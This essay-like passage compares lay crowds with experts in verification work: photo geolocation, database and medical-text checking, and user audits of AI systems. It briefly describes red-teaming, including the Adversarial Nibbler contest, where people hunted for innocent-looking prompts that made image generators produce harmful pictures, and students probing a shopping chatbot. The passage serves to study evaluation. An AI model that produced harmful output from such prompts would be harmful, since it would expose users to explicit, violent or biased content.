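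Votes can also mislead an expert. In the one session where both the crowd and the expert failed, the journalist P. Kim Bui at first disagreed with the two votes for a wrong cell, then changed her mind and chose a cell 400 metres from the target. She, John and Decker all hid the colours at times to avoid being biased by them. Decker said that he and his colleagues normally keep their guesses from one another until everyone has finished. The system could build in this precaution by asking the expert for a first judgement before revealing the votes.

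The researchers told James O'Brien, like the other experts, that the location was inside his search area, but it was not. After six minutes he announced that he had found it, though he said he would need better satellite images to be sure. This is a single case, but the other ten experts also searched knowing that the location was in their area. Investigators rarely know this, so they must decide whether a cell is the place at all, which is harder than deciding which cell looks most like it.

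How much the crowd added is unknown. Venkatagiri and colleagues ran no sessions without a crowd, because real searches take too long to repeat for comparison, and no two experts worked on the same image. There is some reason to doubt that the crowd added much, because four of the six successful experts found the place before the crowd had finished voting on the cell that contained it. Only the police investigator, George, clearly followed the intended sequence of confirming a cell that the crowd had already flagged, and he needed 27 of his 30 minutes. The crowd did help by ruling places out, which the journalist Dakota Flournoy said was what it did best.

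The drawing takes expert time too. George said he would rather have spent an hour on his drawing than ten minutes, because "crap in equals crap out".

AI models now do much of the early work of narrowing down where a photo was taken. In 2019, Venkatagiri and colleagues wrote that software placed fewer than 30% of photos within 200 kilometres of the right spot. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports median errors of 37 and 47 kilometres for its two best models on 6,000 photos, with about 23% of the photos placed within one kilometre. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Postma and Ramalho tested a range of models on 52 previously unpublished photos. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 kilometres, but none came close to finding the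 exact spot every time.

A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, while the average search area in GroundTruth was under seven. A person or another program still has to search the circle and confirm the match. *GeoRC* (2026), a test of how well models explain their answers, reports that human experts and models may now be nearly equal in accuracy but still differ greatly in how well they give evidence that another person can check.

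### Trained novices who also verify

In GroundTruth, lay workers search and the expert verifies. In *OSINT Research Studios*, Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024) also had novices do some of the verification. OSINT (open source intelligence) is investigation using publicly available information. Thirty computer science students spent half a semester learning five tasks. One was discovery, or finding relevant posts. The other four were kinds of verification: tracing who was behind a post, checking a claim, examining an image for clues or manipulation, and geolocation. After that much training, the students were no longer strictly lay raters, though they were hardly experts.

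Five professionals, including a fact-checker, a police officer and a human rights investigator, then each led the class in a real investigation for 75 minutes. The police officer was looking for traces of a murder suspect, but he did not name the suspect and asked only for public photos and videos from a specific mountain range on specific dates. The students sent him 29 items, while an earlier open call to the public had brought in 15. As with the drawing in GroundTruth, the narrow request let strangers help without learning enough to accuse anyone.

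The experts rated how useful each type of task was to their work, giving verification tasks an average of 2.85 out of 3 and discovery tasks 2.4. Two of them thought discovery less relevant because it can leave an investigator with too much material that nobody can verify. These ratings go against the idea that crowds are naturally suited to exploration. Verification is useful even when the crowd only repeats the expert's own result, because the agreement makes him surer of it, whereas a lead he already has is worthless to him. One student felt that he had contributed nothing because the fact-checker kept saying that the class's findings matched his own, but those matches were useful as verification.

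The ratings measure how much the experts wanted such help, not how well the students provided it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not score the 196 submissions against known answers or compare the class with professionals working alone. The experts said that only a fraction of the submissions were exactly what they had asked for, and some students had copied news articles without checking them. Students also scored their own submissions, but the session averages ranged from 1.67 to 1.93 out of 2, too uniformly high to help much in telling good work from bad. The fact-checker said he would still want to check the facts himself. The students' verification is better understood as preparation, since they collected the archived link, date and likely place that an expert needs to decide quickly.

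### How a chatbot's answer differs from a photograph

Venkatagiri and colleagues had the photograph's coordinates, so they could tell without relying on any expert's opinion that John was wrong and three untrained workers were right. Some statements in a chatbot's answer can be checked just as firmly, such as whether a court case it cites exists. But when a physician dismisses a lay rater's worry about a piece of health advice, there is usually no independent record that shows who is right.

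The number of faults in an answer is also unknown. There may be none or several, so finding one doesn't mean the work is finished, whereas the search for a photograph's one location ends when someone finds it. A reviewer who knows that lay raters have flagged an answer may also, like O'Brien, find what she has been led to expect.

In judging AI outputs, a partial counterpart to the drawing is a list of faults that an expert writes for lay raters before they read a chatbot's answers. The list should help with faults she knows about, but it can't include one that has never occurred to her. Raters who keep strictly to the list will miss that fault, just as GroundTruth's workers could not notice a clue that was missing from the drawing.

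False leads also take far more of an expert's time when she is judging AI outputs. GroundTruth's crowd left 57% of the cells for the expert, which is tolerable when she can dismiss most wrong cells after a short look. The professional comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour each. If a crowd left the expert 57 of 100 such comparisons, she would have more than a week of full-time reading.

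## Checking databases and medical text: experts find errors and lay workers verify them

In GroundTruth, a crowd searched and an expert confirmed the match. Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Linked Data Quality Issues via Crowdsourcing*, reversed the roles by having experts look for errors and paid lay workers decide which ones were real. The study used DBpedia, a database that software extracts from Wikipedia and stores as Linked Data, a standard format that lets programs connect facts from different databases. Each entry has a subject, a property and a value, such as "Elvis Presley, date of birth, 1935-01-08". This division of work makes sense if spotting a suspect entry requires knowledge of the format, but confirming the error only requires comparing the entry with a Wikipedia page.

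The study covers three types of error. An entry may have the wrong value, as when it gives a footballer's birthplace as Puebla F.C., which is a club. It may have the wrong datatype or language tag, the label that identifies the kind of value. For example, one entry tags "Vicks" as German, although the brand's German name is Wick. Or it may link to a page or image unrelated to the subject.

### Two ways to staff the same search

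Acosta and colleagues adapted Find-Fix-Verify, an existing pattern in which one group marks what needs attention, another repairs it and a third checks the repairs. They left out the repair step because one fault in the extraction software can cause the same error in many entries, and correcting the software takes less work.

In the first workflow, 58 Linked Data experts competed for three weeks to evaluate the most subjects, with a tablet worth 300 euros as the prize. They checked about 33,400 entries on 521 subjects and flagged 1,512. After the team removed duplicates and dead links, 1,073 flagged entries remained for the Verify stage. Five lay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each one, and the majority decided. The workers checked one type of error at a time, often with the Wikipedia value or a preview of the linked page beside the entry. They did not know that an expert had flagged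 the entries. This stage took four days and cost $43, partly because the workers earned only $1.24 to $2.01 an hour.

In the second workflow, lay workers both found and verified errors. Three of them looked at each entry in the Find stage, which cost $137.58. They flagged 26,835 of the 30,658 entries they got through, or 88%, whereas the experts had flagged under 5%. The team sent a sample of 1,073 to other lay workers for verification. Many entries had flags for more than one type of error, and verifying every flag at the same price would have cost about $1,400, roughly ten times as much as the Find stage.

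The table gives the precision of each stage, meaning the share of flagged entries that really were wrong.

| Error type (entries verified in each workflow) | Experts find | Lay workers verify the experts' flags | Lay workers find | Lay workers verify the lay flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value (509) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Wrong datatype or language tag (341) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
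| Wrong link (223) | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Lay verification helped most with the links that experts flagged as wrong. Of these 223 links, only 34 were wrong. The lay workers confirmed 33 of the 34 errors and only ten of the 189 false alarms. Half of the false alarms were links to a page about the same thing in another database, and most of the rest were images, including maps and coats of arms of the places concerned. Acosta and colleagues suspect that having to leave the contest's software discouraged the experts from checking links. The prize also gave them a reason to hurry. The lay workers had a preview on their screens, so the difference between the groups has as much to do with working conditions as with knowledge.

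The two groups made different mistakes when checking for wrong values. Experts flagged values that looked odd but were correct, such as "Crew of 81" for a type of patrol ship. Lay workers accepted some values that made no sense but matched Wikipedia, such as "See text" as a subdivision of a genus of fish. Overall, the lay workers cut the false alarms from 144 to 35 and kept 307 of the roughly 365 real errors.

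Lay verification failed for datatypes despite a precision of 0.91, because the workers rejected about half of the real errors (a sensitivity of 0.48). Most of these rejections involved entries like one that stores the birth year 1933 as a number. Someone who doesn't know that the format has a separate type for years will reasonably answer that 1933 is a number. If that answer counts as correct, sensitivity rises to 0.82. Extra votes did not help, since the first worker's answers alone had a sensitivity of 0.52. A verifier can therefore have high precision and still reject many real findings, and the experts who made those findings wouldn't know unless someone also measured sensitivity.

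In the all-lay workflow, a second group of workers corrected the first group's careless mistakes but not its misunderstandings. The first group raised 46 false alarms about dates and places of birth, and the second cleared 38 of them. The second group was also good at deciding whether a word was in a particular language when asked only that. However, both groups rejected map coordinates because DBpedia writes them as decimals and Wikipedia uses degrees and minutes. Many links led to technical category names with no readable description. Members of the second group agreed well on links (a kappa of 0.72) but wrongly confirmed as errors most of the correct entries they saw.

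The two Verify columns are not directly comparable because language tags made up 307 of the 341 datatype entries in the all-lay sample, while the experts' flags included far more numbers. Two of the paper's authors also made the reference standard, and their kappa on the experts' sample was only 0.45 to 0.57 before discussion, so small differences in the table mean little.

Neither workflow shows how many errors nobody flagged. When Acosta and colleagues ran RDFUnit, a program that tests entries against rules, it found errors the experts had missed. One rule caught 51 people's heights that were recorded in the wrong unit but would look normal to anyone reading the number.

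### When experts read in what they already know

The contest gives little evidence on whether expertise itself misleads people, because haste and awkward software could explain the experts' worst results. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) tested this more directly in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*. They highlighted two terms in each of a set of sentences from medical research abstracts and asked what relation the sentence expressed between them, such as one causing or treating the other. Developers use such labels to train software that extracts facts from text.

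Lay workers and experts both labelled 975 sentences. For each sentence, fifteen lay workers chose from 14 options, for a total of $0.66. One expert decided whether a single proposed relation was present, for $2.00. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken their licensing exam.

The way the team selected sentences could mislead anyone with medical knowledge. Software picked many of them because a medical vocabulary already listed their two terms as related, so an expert would often know that the relation was true whether or not the sentence stated it. One sentence reports only that a man "was the first to describe the relation between" haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a form of joint damage. Experts marked it as stating that haemophilia causes the arthropathy, which is true but not stated in the sentence. Another sentence reported that two methods had both detected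 a patient's liver tumour and the fluid in the abdomen, and an expert marked the tumour as the cause of the fluid.

Dumitrache and colleagues describe this as a tendency among the experts, whose judgement was biased by their professional knowledge. A physician reading a chatbot's answer could similarly fill in a warning from memory without noticing that the answer leaves it out. Lay workers erred differently, by noticing that a sentence expressed a relation but attaching it to the wrong terms. For example, when a sentence mentioned influenza treatments "such as antivirals and antibiotics", some marked one of these drugs as treating the other.

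### Scoring the disagreement

A majority vote among the 15 workers would discard the minority's answers. The team's own method, CrowdTruth, instead uses them to estimate how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. A relation's score is its number of votes divided by the square root of the sum of the squared votes for every option. One sentence calls a bone disease a complication of kidney failure. Ten votes went to "cause", two to "symptom" and one each to three other relations, so the score for "cause" is

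10 / √(10² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 10 / √107 = 0.97.

The score depends on how the other votes are distributed. Suppose six of 15 workers choose "cause" and the other nine each choose a different option. The score for "cause" is 6/√45, or 0.89. If the other nine all choose "none", it falls to 6/√117, or 0.55. "Cause" loses a majority vote in both cases, but with a cut-off of 0.6 it counts only in the first. That is sensible, because workers who agree on "none" share a rival reading, while scattered votes suggest only that the sentence is confusing. But the method gives a lone dissenter's choice a low score. If the other 14 workers agree on another option, her choice scores 0.07, even if it is correct.

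*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives fuller results for the same 975 sentences. Sensitivity here is the share of actual relations that a method marked.

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lay workers, CrowdTruth score | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 15 lay workers, majority vote | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| One expert | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

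The difference between CrowdTruth and the experts could easily be due to chance. A single lay worker reached an accuracy of only 0.75. The 2017 paper scored the two relations separately on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. The crowd scored 0.91 against the experts' 0.84 for "cause", and 0.97 against 0.91 for "treat", but only the second difference was statistically significant. So a group of lay workers can match one medical student at about a third of the price. That is useful, but it doesn't show that they would match the combined answers of several experts.

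The table also shows that the haemophilia example can explain only some of the experts' errors. Their precision and sensitivity are nearly equal, so they missed relations about as often as they added absent ones. One expert, for example, failed to mark clomipramine as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in a sentence about evidence that it works. The crowd added absent relations more often than the experts did. Reading prior knowledge into a text is a distinctive expert mistake, but these figures don't suggest that it makes experts worse overall.

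The reference standard may slightly favour the crowd, because Dumitrache and colleagues accepted any answer on which the crowd and the expert agreed and decided the rest themselves. They also report CrowdTruth's results at the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences. When they scored the crowd against the experts' labels instead of the reference standard, CrowdTruth did no better than a majority vote on the medical task.

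It is also hard to distinguish consistently between what a sentence states and what it implies. In the 2017 paper, the team counted an expert as wrong for marking a clotting protein as a treatment for a bleeding disorder, because the sentence only linked low levels of the protein to bleeding. But they counted the crowd as wrong for not making a similar inference, that niacin treats pellagra, from a sentence that only described pellagra as a lack of niacin.

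The best cut-off was much lower when workers had to come up with answers themselves. In the 2018 paper, workers read news sentences and highlighted the words that described events. A cut-off of 0.05 worked best, which is close to accepting every word that any worker highlighted. It found 93% of the event words, compared with 38% for a majority vote, with almost no loss of precision. People who search freely often find different correct answers, so a majority vote discards many of them.

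### Choosing which answers an expert should check

An organisation with many crowd answers and a few hours of expert time has to choose which answers the expert should check. Nguyen, Duong and colleagues developed an algorithm for this in *Minimizing Efforts in Validating Crowd Answers*. It resembles systems that send an AI output to people when an automated rater's confidence is low, but it also accounts for what checking each answer would reveal about the others.

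1. Estimate each worker's error pattern and the probability of each possible label for every item. A worker's error pattern is a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. These estimates depend on each other, so the program alternates between them until they settle.
2. For each unchecked item, work out how much uncertainty would remain across the whole set if the expert checked it. Average over the possible expert answers, weighted by their probabilities.
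3. Ask the expert to label the item that would remove the most uncertainty.
4. Treat the expert's label as certain, update all the estimates and return to step 2, until the results are good enough or the expert's time runs out.

The method measures uncertainty by entropy. For an item with two possible labels, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when the labels are equally likely and 0 when one label is certain.

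In a small example, four items are each either faulty or sound. Ann and Ben have labelled items 1, 2 and 3 and disagree on all of them. Cal and Dee have labelled only item 4, and they disagree on it. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that one of Ann and Ben is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, but we don't know which. Every item then has an even chance of being faulty, so the uncertainties of the four items add up to 4 bits.

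If the expert checks item 1 and agrees with Ann, the chance that Ann is the reliable one rises from 50% to 90%. Her chance of being right on each of items 2 and 3 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty per item. Total uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 2.36, a gain of 1.64 bits. By symmetry, the gain is the same if the expert agrees with Ben. Checking item 4 would settle only that item, for a gain of 1 bit.

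| Item | Labelled by | Gain from checking it first | Gain from checking it second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Ben | 1.64 bits | already checked |
| 2 | Ann and Ben | 1.64 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 3 | Ann and Ben | 1.64 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 4 | Cal and Dee | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

The expert therefore starts with one of the first three items and then moves to item 4, because a second check on Ann and Ben would reveal less. If the expert followed a simpler rule of always checking the most uncertain item, it would not determine which of the four to check first.

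That simpler rule was the baseline in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Their full method, which sometimes picks items likely to expose careless workers instead, saved up to half of the expert's effort when the aim was to get every label right. On a set of bird photographs, the full method got more than 95% of the labels right after the expert had checked 10% of them, while the baseline needed about 50%. An extended version, in *Answer Validation for Generic Crowdsourcing Tasks with Minimal Efforts* (2017), saved up to 60%, and in most cases its labels were close to perfect after the expert had checked 15% of the items.

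The original paper also compares paying for expert checks with paying for more crowd answers. Expert checks were better value unless an expert cost around 100 times as much as a crowd worker. The comparison assumes a crowd wage of $2 an hour. An attorney at $400 an hour would be too expensive by that standard, but paying the crowd more than $4 an hour would bring the ratio below 100.

These savings depend on the expert being right. In the main experiments, the researchers simulated the expert using the known correct labels. When five people did the checking instead, they made no mistakes on the sentiment of tweets, but 8% of their answers on the sentiment of scientific articles were wrong. In every such case, the checker had seen the crowd's combined answer and confirmed it even though it was wrong. As a safeguard, the team's method recalculates each checked label without the expert's answer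 and flags it for reconsideration if the result differs from the expert's answer. This caught nearly all the random mistakes that the team inserted in simulations, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the expert shares with workers rated as reliable.

The 2017 paper defines the expert as a trusted checker, such as the person who set the task, and the method treats her answer as the truth. A biased answer can therefore affect items she never sees. Suppose item 1 is like the haemophilia sentence. Ann reads it correctly, but the expert, who knows the relation is true, sides with Ben. Ann's chance of being right on items 2 and 3 drops from 50% to 18%, so the program will prefer Ben's answers there too. Nguyen and colleagues keep suspected workers' answers and restore them if later checks support those workers. That would help Ann if the expert's mistake were a slip, but not if the expert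 read every sentence the same way.

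## Audits by ordinary users: the public reports harms and practitioners assess them

In a user audit, the people who use an AI system choose what to test and decide what looks harmful, whereas the crowds in the earlier cases worked on material that someone else had picked, such as police files, squares of a satellite map or entries in a database. Practitioners, the staff who evaluate or maintain such systems, then judge the users' reports. This process is the closest match in AI evaluation to lay exploration followed by expert verification.

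Some user audits begin without an organiser. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, reports that Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none. In 2021 the company ran a contest to find bias in the same software, and some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some audits of this kind have led large companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

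An audit usually starts when a user sees an output that troubles them. They record it and compare notes with other users, who try similar inputs. If the problem recurs, the users form a hypothesis, such as "the cropping favours lighter faces", and gather cases for and against it. Practitioners then decide whether to act on the report. They know the system and the company's policies, but they often have no training in the subject of the complaint, so they are not always expert reviewers of the harm.

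DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues point out in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* that it is not well understood why users are often so good at auditing algorithms. Part of the reason may be that users know different things. One participant in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), for example, spent much of her time checking what an AI system got wrong about particular types of shark.

### Turning twenty labels into an audit

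One person's complaint about a content filter is easy to dismiss as an anecdote, and few people have time to label thousands of comments to prove a pattern. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this with a program called IndieLabel. They used it to audit Perspective API, software that news publishers have used to screen readers' comments by scoring how toxic they are.

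*A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the procedure. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set includes extra comments near the boundary between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, the program learns to predict how she would rate thousands of others. It uses collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations. Perspective's training data records how individual annotators rated each comment, and the program draws on the annotators whose ratings resemble hers.

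She then picks a topic, or defines one with a string of words, and sees a chart of the comments where Perspective's ratings differ from her predicted ratings. She reads them, selects the convincing ones and explains the problem in a report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. Working separately, they found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, which had shown, for example, that Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to text that mentions race or gender. They also found that Perspective missed veiled hate that spreads a stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed, problems that had received little attention.

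Experts had already confirmed the problems that participants rediscovered, which makes it harder to dismiss the participants' other reports as noise. But seventeen people are too few to show how often an audit like this finds something new.

IndieLabel is probably weakest for the most unusual objections. If hardly any of the original annotators shared a user's view, the program has little relevant data besides her own 20 answers, and it may not show her the comments that would prove her case. She can rate more comments to improve the predictions, but then the tool saves her less time.

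The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community. More labelling will not settle this disagreement, so the developer has to choose which view to follow.

### Raters from the groups a comment concerns

IndieLabel's participants drew on their own experience and that of their communities. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether members of a group label comments about it differently from other people. They took 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing the news. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were a general sample. Five raters from each of three pools of Americans labelled every comment. One pool was African American, one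 was LGBTQ, and the third was a control pool whose members belonged to neither group.

The overall differences were small and not all in the same direction. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The gap was widest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's. But for insults, the control pool's odds were 7% higher than the African American pool's.

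The pools disagreed more sharply over particular comments than their averages suggest. For each group, the mean toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale on about one comment in eight. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' scores matched exactly. Where the African American and control pools disagreed this much, the control pool found 7.2% of the comments toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. Goyal and colleagues warn against treating this gap as statistically significant, but it fits the complaint that outsiders object to reclaimed slurs that the community accepts.

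Two control pools would also have differed by a point on some comments, and any ten readers may disagree about comments on identity. With only one control pool, the study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the raters' identities. The recruiting company also kept the candidates who scored highest on a screening test, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from. The results are a good reason to have some members of a group rate comments about it, though they don't show that those members' ratings are correct.

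### When trained raters check the public's reports

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 to find innocent-looking prompts that led AI to generate harmful pictures. In the contest, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of a prompt and a picture. Fourteen professional raters with safety training then checked the submissions, with five raters judging each pair.

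| Type of harm | Reported by participants | Seen by at least one of five raters | Seen by at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Some totals rise because raters could identify a type of harm that the participant had not mentioned. Under a majority-vote rule, raters confirmed most of the explicit pictures but almost no bias. Even under the any-vote rule, the count for bias is well under half the number that participants reported.

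Either the public saw a great deal of bias that wasn't there, or the trained raters missed real bias. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Consumers also report more bias in AI health answers than physicians do.

The study by Rastogi and colleagues reassessed 1,000 pairs, all from this contest. A participant had called each pair unsafe, but a majority of the policy-trained raters agreed on only 24% of them. For 307 of the 450 bias pairs, the policy raters and two automated safety filters all disagreed with the participant.

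The study's larger and more varied pool saw bias in pictures that the policy raters had passed, which suggests that the check was discarding real objections. But part of the difference between the two groups may come from how Rastogi and colleagues scored harm. Each person in the pool rated both how harmful they found a picture and how harmful they thought others would find it, and the team used the higher score, which made a finding of harm more likely.

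The contest's scoring may also have discouraged unusual reports. Participants earned points for each trained rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so a picture that troubled only the person who submitted it earned nothing. A creativity bonus multiplied the score, but a score of zero stayed at zero. Participants who wanted to rank highly therefore had good reason to look for harms that the raters already recognised.

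The checking also took more than 630 hours of the raters' time. Each of the 1,518 pairs received five judgements, and the raters spent just over five minutes on each judgement.

### What makes a report usable

WeAudit, a system from 2025, is meant to improve users' reports before practitioners see them. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, say its design involved both users and industry practitioners. The system guides people auditing image generators through six activities: exploring prompts, inspecting the pictures, reflecting on possible harms, reporting them, discussing the reports and verifying them. Users can learn from worked examples and see what others have tried.

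In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Practitioners thought they could act on the reports and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. However, a practitioner can find a report clear and convincing even when it is wrong. The study evaluated the system as a whole, so it is unclear which of the six activities helped.

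Park and colleagues built a successor that adds AI assistants. One suggests what to try, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report. In their experiment, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, spending 12 minutes with the assistants and 12 without.

Without help, the students succeeded on only 11 of 248 attempts, or about once every 77 minutes of testing. With the assistants, they succeeded on 51 of 310, or once every 17 minutes. Nearly half the students found nothing in either round. These low yields may understate what users can do, since the students were working to a classroom timetable on a product they may never have needed. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) similarly questions whether the usual practice of recruiting auditors through general crowdwork platforms gives the most productive results.

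The assistants also led individual students to try more approaches, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the seventy students, working separately and without the assistants, had already covered every approach on the researchers' list between them, even though each tried only two or three on average.

The effect on the students' own judgement was less welcome. The assistant that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, but only 51 of the attempts had succeeded. Students still chose the same category of failure as the assistant in 264 of the flagged exchanges, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with the AI, and 14% when working alone. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

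A practitioner may mistake such a report for a user's view when it is largely the assistant's. The assistants may also miss harms that the chatbot failed to avoid, because they all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. An audit that relies on lay raters for a different perspective should ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's.

Park and colleagues then gave the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested, how often each kind of attempt had succeeded and how each finding had come about. They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attempt after a repair, and to check that the AI assistants themselves were reliable. Much of this is information that no single user has. She doesn't know, for example, how many other people tried the same thing and saw nothing, so the system has to record unsuccessful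 attempts as well.

Practitioners' categories can also filter out reports. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes how teams that test AI for harm use lists of known risks to decide which harms to look for and which groups of users to consider. Park and colleagues' system sorts failures into eight types, with no "other" category. The picture contest had an "other" option, and participants used it 94 times. If a form has no place for an objection, the person filling it in must either misfile it or leave it out, and a practitioner who looks only at the totals won't learn of it.

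*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that instead records what users were trying to do and whether they thought the answer succeeded. Practitioners can then form categories from these accounts, though someone still has to read the accounts.

### Telling a useful objection from noise

A practitioner with hundreds of reports needs a way to decide which unusual ones to investigate. She can ask whether anyone can reproduce the problem, whether people with the same experience share the objection, and whether the user named a mechanism. A "yes" to any of these is a reason to look further, but a "no" is weaker evidence against the report than it seems.

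A chatbot's answers vary, so one failed attempt to reproduce a problem is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. If a fault appears in 4% of answers, ten attempts will miss it about two times in three, and it takes 74 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Some faults exist only as patterns across many outputs. A single picture of a male surgeon proves nothing, but 97 men in 100 pictures of surgeons would be hard to dismiss.

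Reproducing an output doesn't settle whether it is harmful, however. The trained raters in the picture contest saw the same images that participants had reported, and they disagreed about what the images meant. In such cases, it helps to ask other people with the relevant experience.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a picture contains an insult that 60% of one community would recognise and nobody else would. The community makes up 5% of the general pool of raters, so a randomly chosen rater has a 3% chance of flagging the picture. A majority of a random five-person panel would flag it about once in 4,000 times. Under the any-vote rule, where one flag is enough, the same panel would flag it 14% of the time. A majority of five people from the community would flag it 68% of the time. If a practitioner sends a user's report of the picture to a general panel, the report will almost certainly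 look like noise.

Rastogi and colleagues used a measure that can help in choosing the panel. They divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everybody else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but only 1.12 for Black raters of all ages and 1.04 for all raters aged 18 to 27. A panel of "people with the same experience" may therefore have to come from a fairly narrow group.

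Even then, a practitioner shouldn't expect consensus. Inter-rater reliability across the whole pool was only 0.24, and IndieLabel's participants could not agree about a single slur. A cheaper step is to ask reviewers how harmful other people would find the output. Black and white raters' scores were closer on that question than on how harmful they found the picture themselves, which suggests people can partly allow for reactions they don't share. Asking a language model to play a member of the group worked less well. Rastogi and colleagues tried a small model, and its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.23 with those of real raters.

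A report that explains why a system fails is valuable because practitioners can test the explanation on new cases. If Perspective scores a word as toxic regardless of how the speaker uses it, it should also make mistakes with other communities that use harsh words among themselves. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this prediction, in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

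But people often notice a harm without knowing what caused it. The contest's participants said they had used no particular method to get about half of the pictures they submitted. Requiring an explanation on the form would have discouraged many of those reports or led people to guess.

It makes sense to run the cheaper check first. Software can repeat a user's prompt many times for very little money, so it can test every report. A panel of people with the relevant experience costs more and is most useful for outputs that recur but that practitioners consider harmless, which is where the contest's first check seems to have lost the most.

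### The missing comparison with experts alone

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the whole sequence on AI outputs, from the users' search to the experts' verification, with experts working alone. Park and colleagues compared users who had AI assistants with users who did not. Lam and colleagues could compare their participants' findings with earlier expert audits, but those experts had not used the same tool or worked for the same length of time. Rastogi and colleagues came closest, because trained raters and a larger public pool judged the same pictures. But the public had found those pictures, so the study can't show what experts would have found by searching themselves.

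A fair comparison would give users and experts the same budget and count the checking of users' reports as part of the users' budget. The 630 hours spent on checking in the contest would have been enough for a long search by experts. People from the affected groups would also have to help decide which findings were real. Otherwise, correct objections that practitioners found unfamiliar would again be counted as false alarms.

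## Health answers rated by physicians, equity experts and consumers

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Google tested Med-PaLM, a language model for medical questions. Nine clinicians judged answers on twelve points, such as whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, left out something important or might cause harm. Five lay raters in India judged only how well an answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was.

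A lay rater who thought an answer was dangerous could therefore record this only by calling it unhelpful. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that lay raters found 89% of Med-PaLM 2's answers addressed the question directly, up from 74% for the original Med-PaLM. Patients care about directness, but this result doesn't show whether lay raters can spot a medical fault, because nobody asked them to look for one. Researchers still give lay and expert raters different questions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how understandable, trustworthy and supportive the answers were, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy.

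### One question for three groups

In a study for Google, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Med-PaLM 2. The raters were 11 physicians, nine experts in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups) and 262 American consumers with no training in either subject. The researchers asked all three groups whether an answer contained no, minor or significant bias concerning aspects of identity such as race, gender or income.

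Raters who saw bias then chose from six kinds: an answer could be inaccurate for some groups, ignore their experiences, stereotype them, leave out social causes of ill health, accept a biased premise in the question, or deprive some people of care or information. To assess bias, raters in the earlier Med-PaLM evaluations had judged only whether an answer contained information that was inaccurate or inapplicable for some demographic group. Raters reported substantially more bias with the fuller definition.

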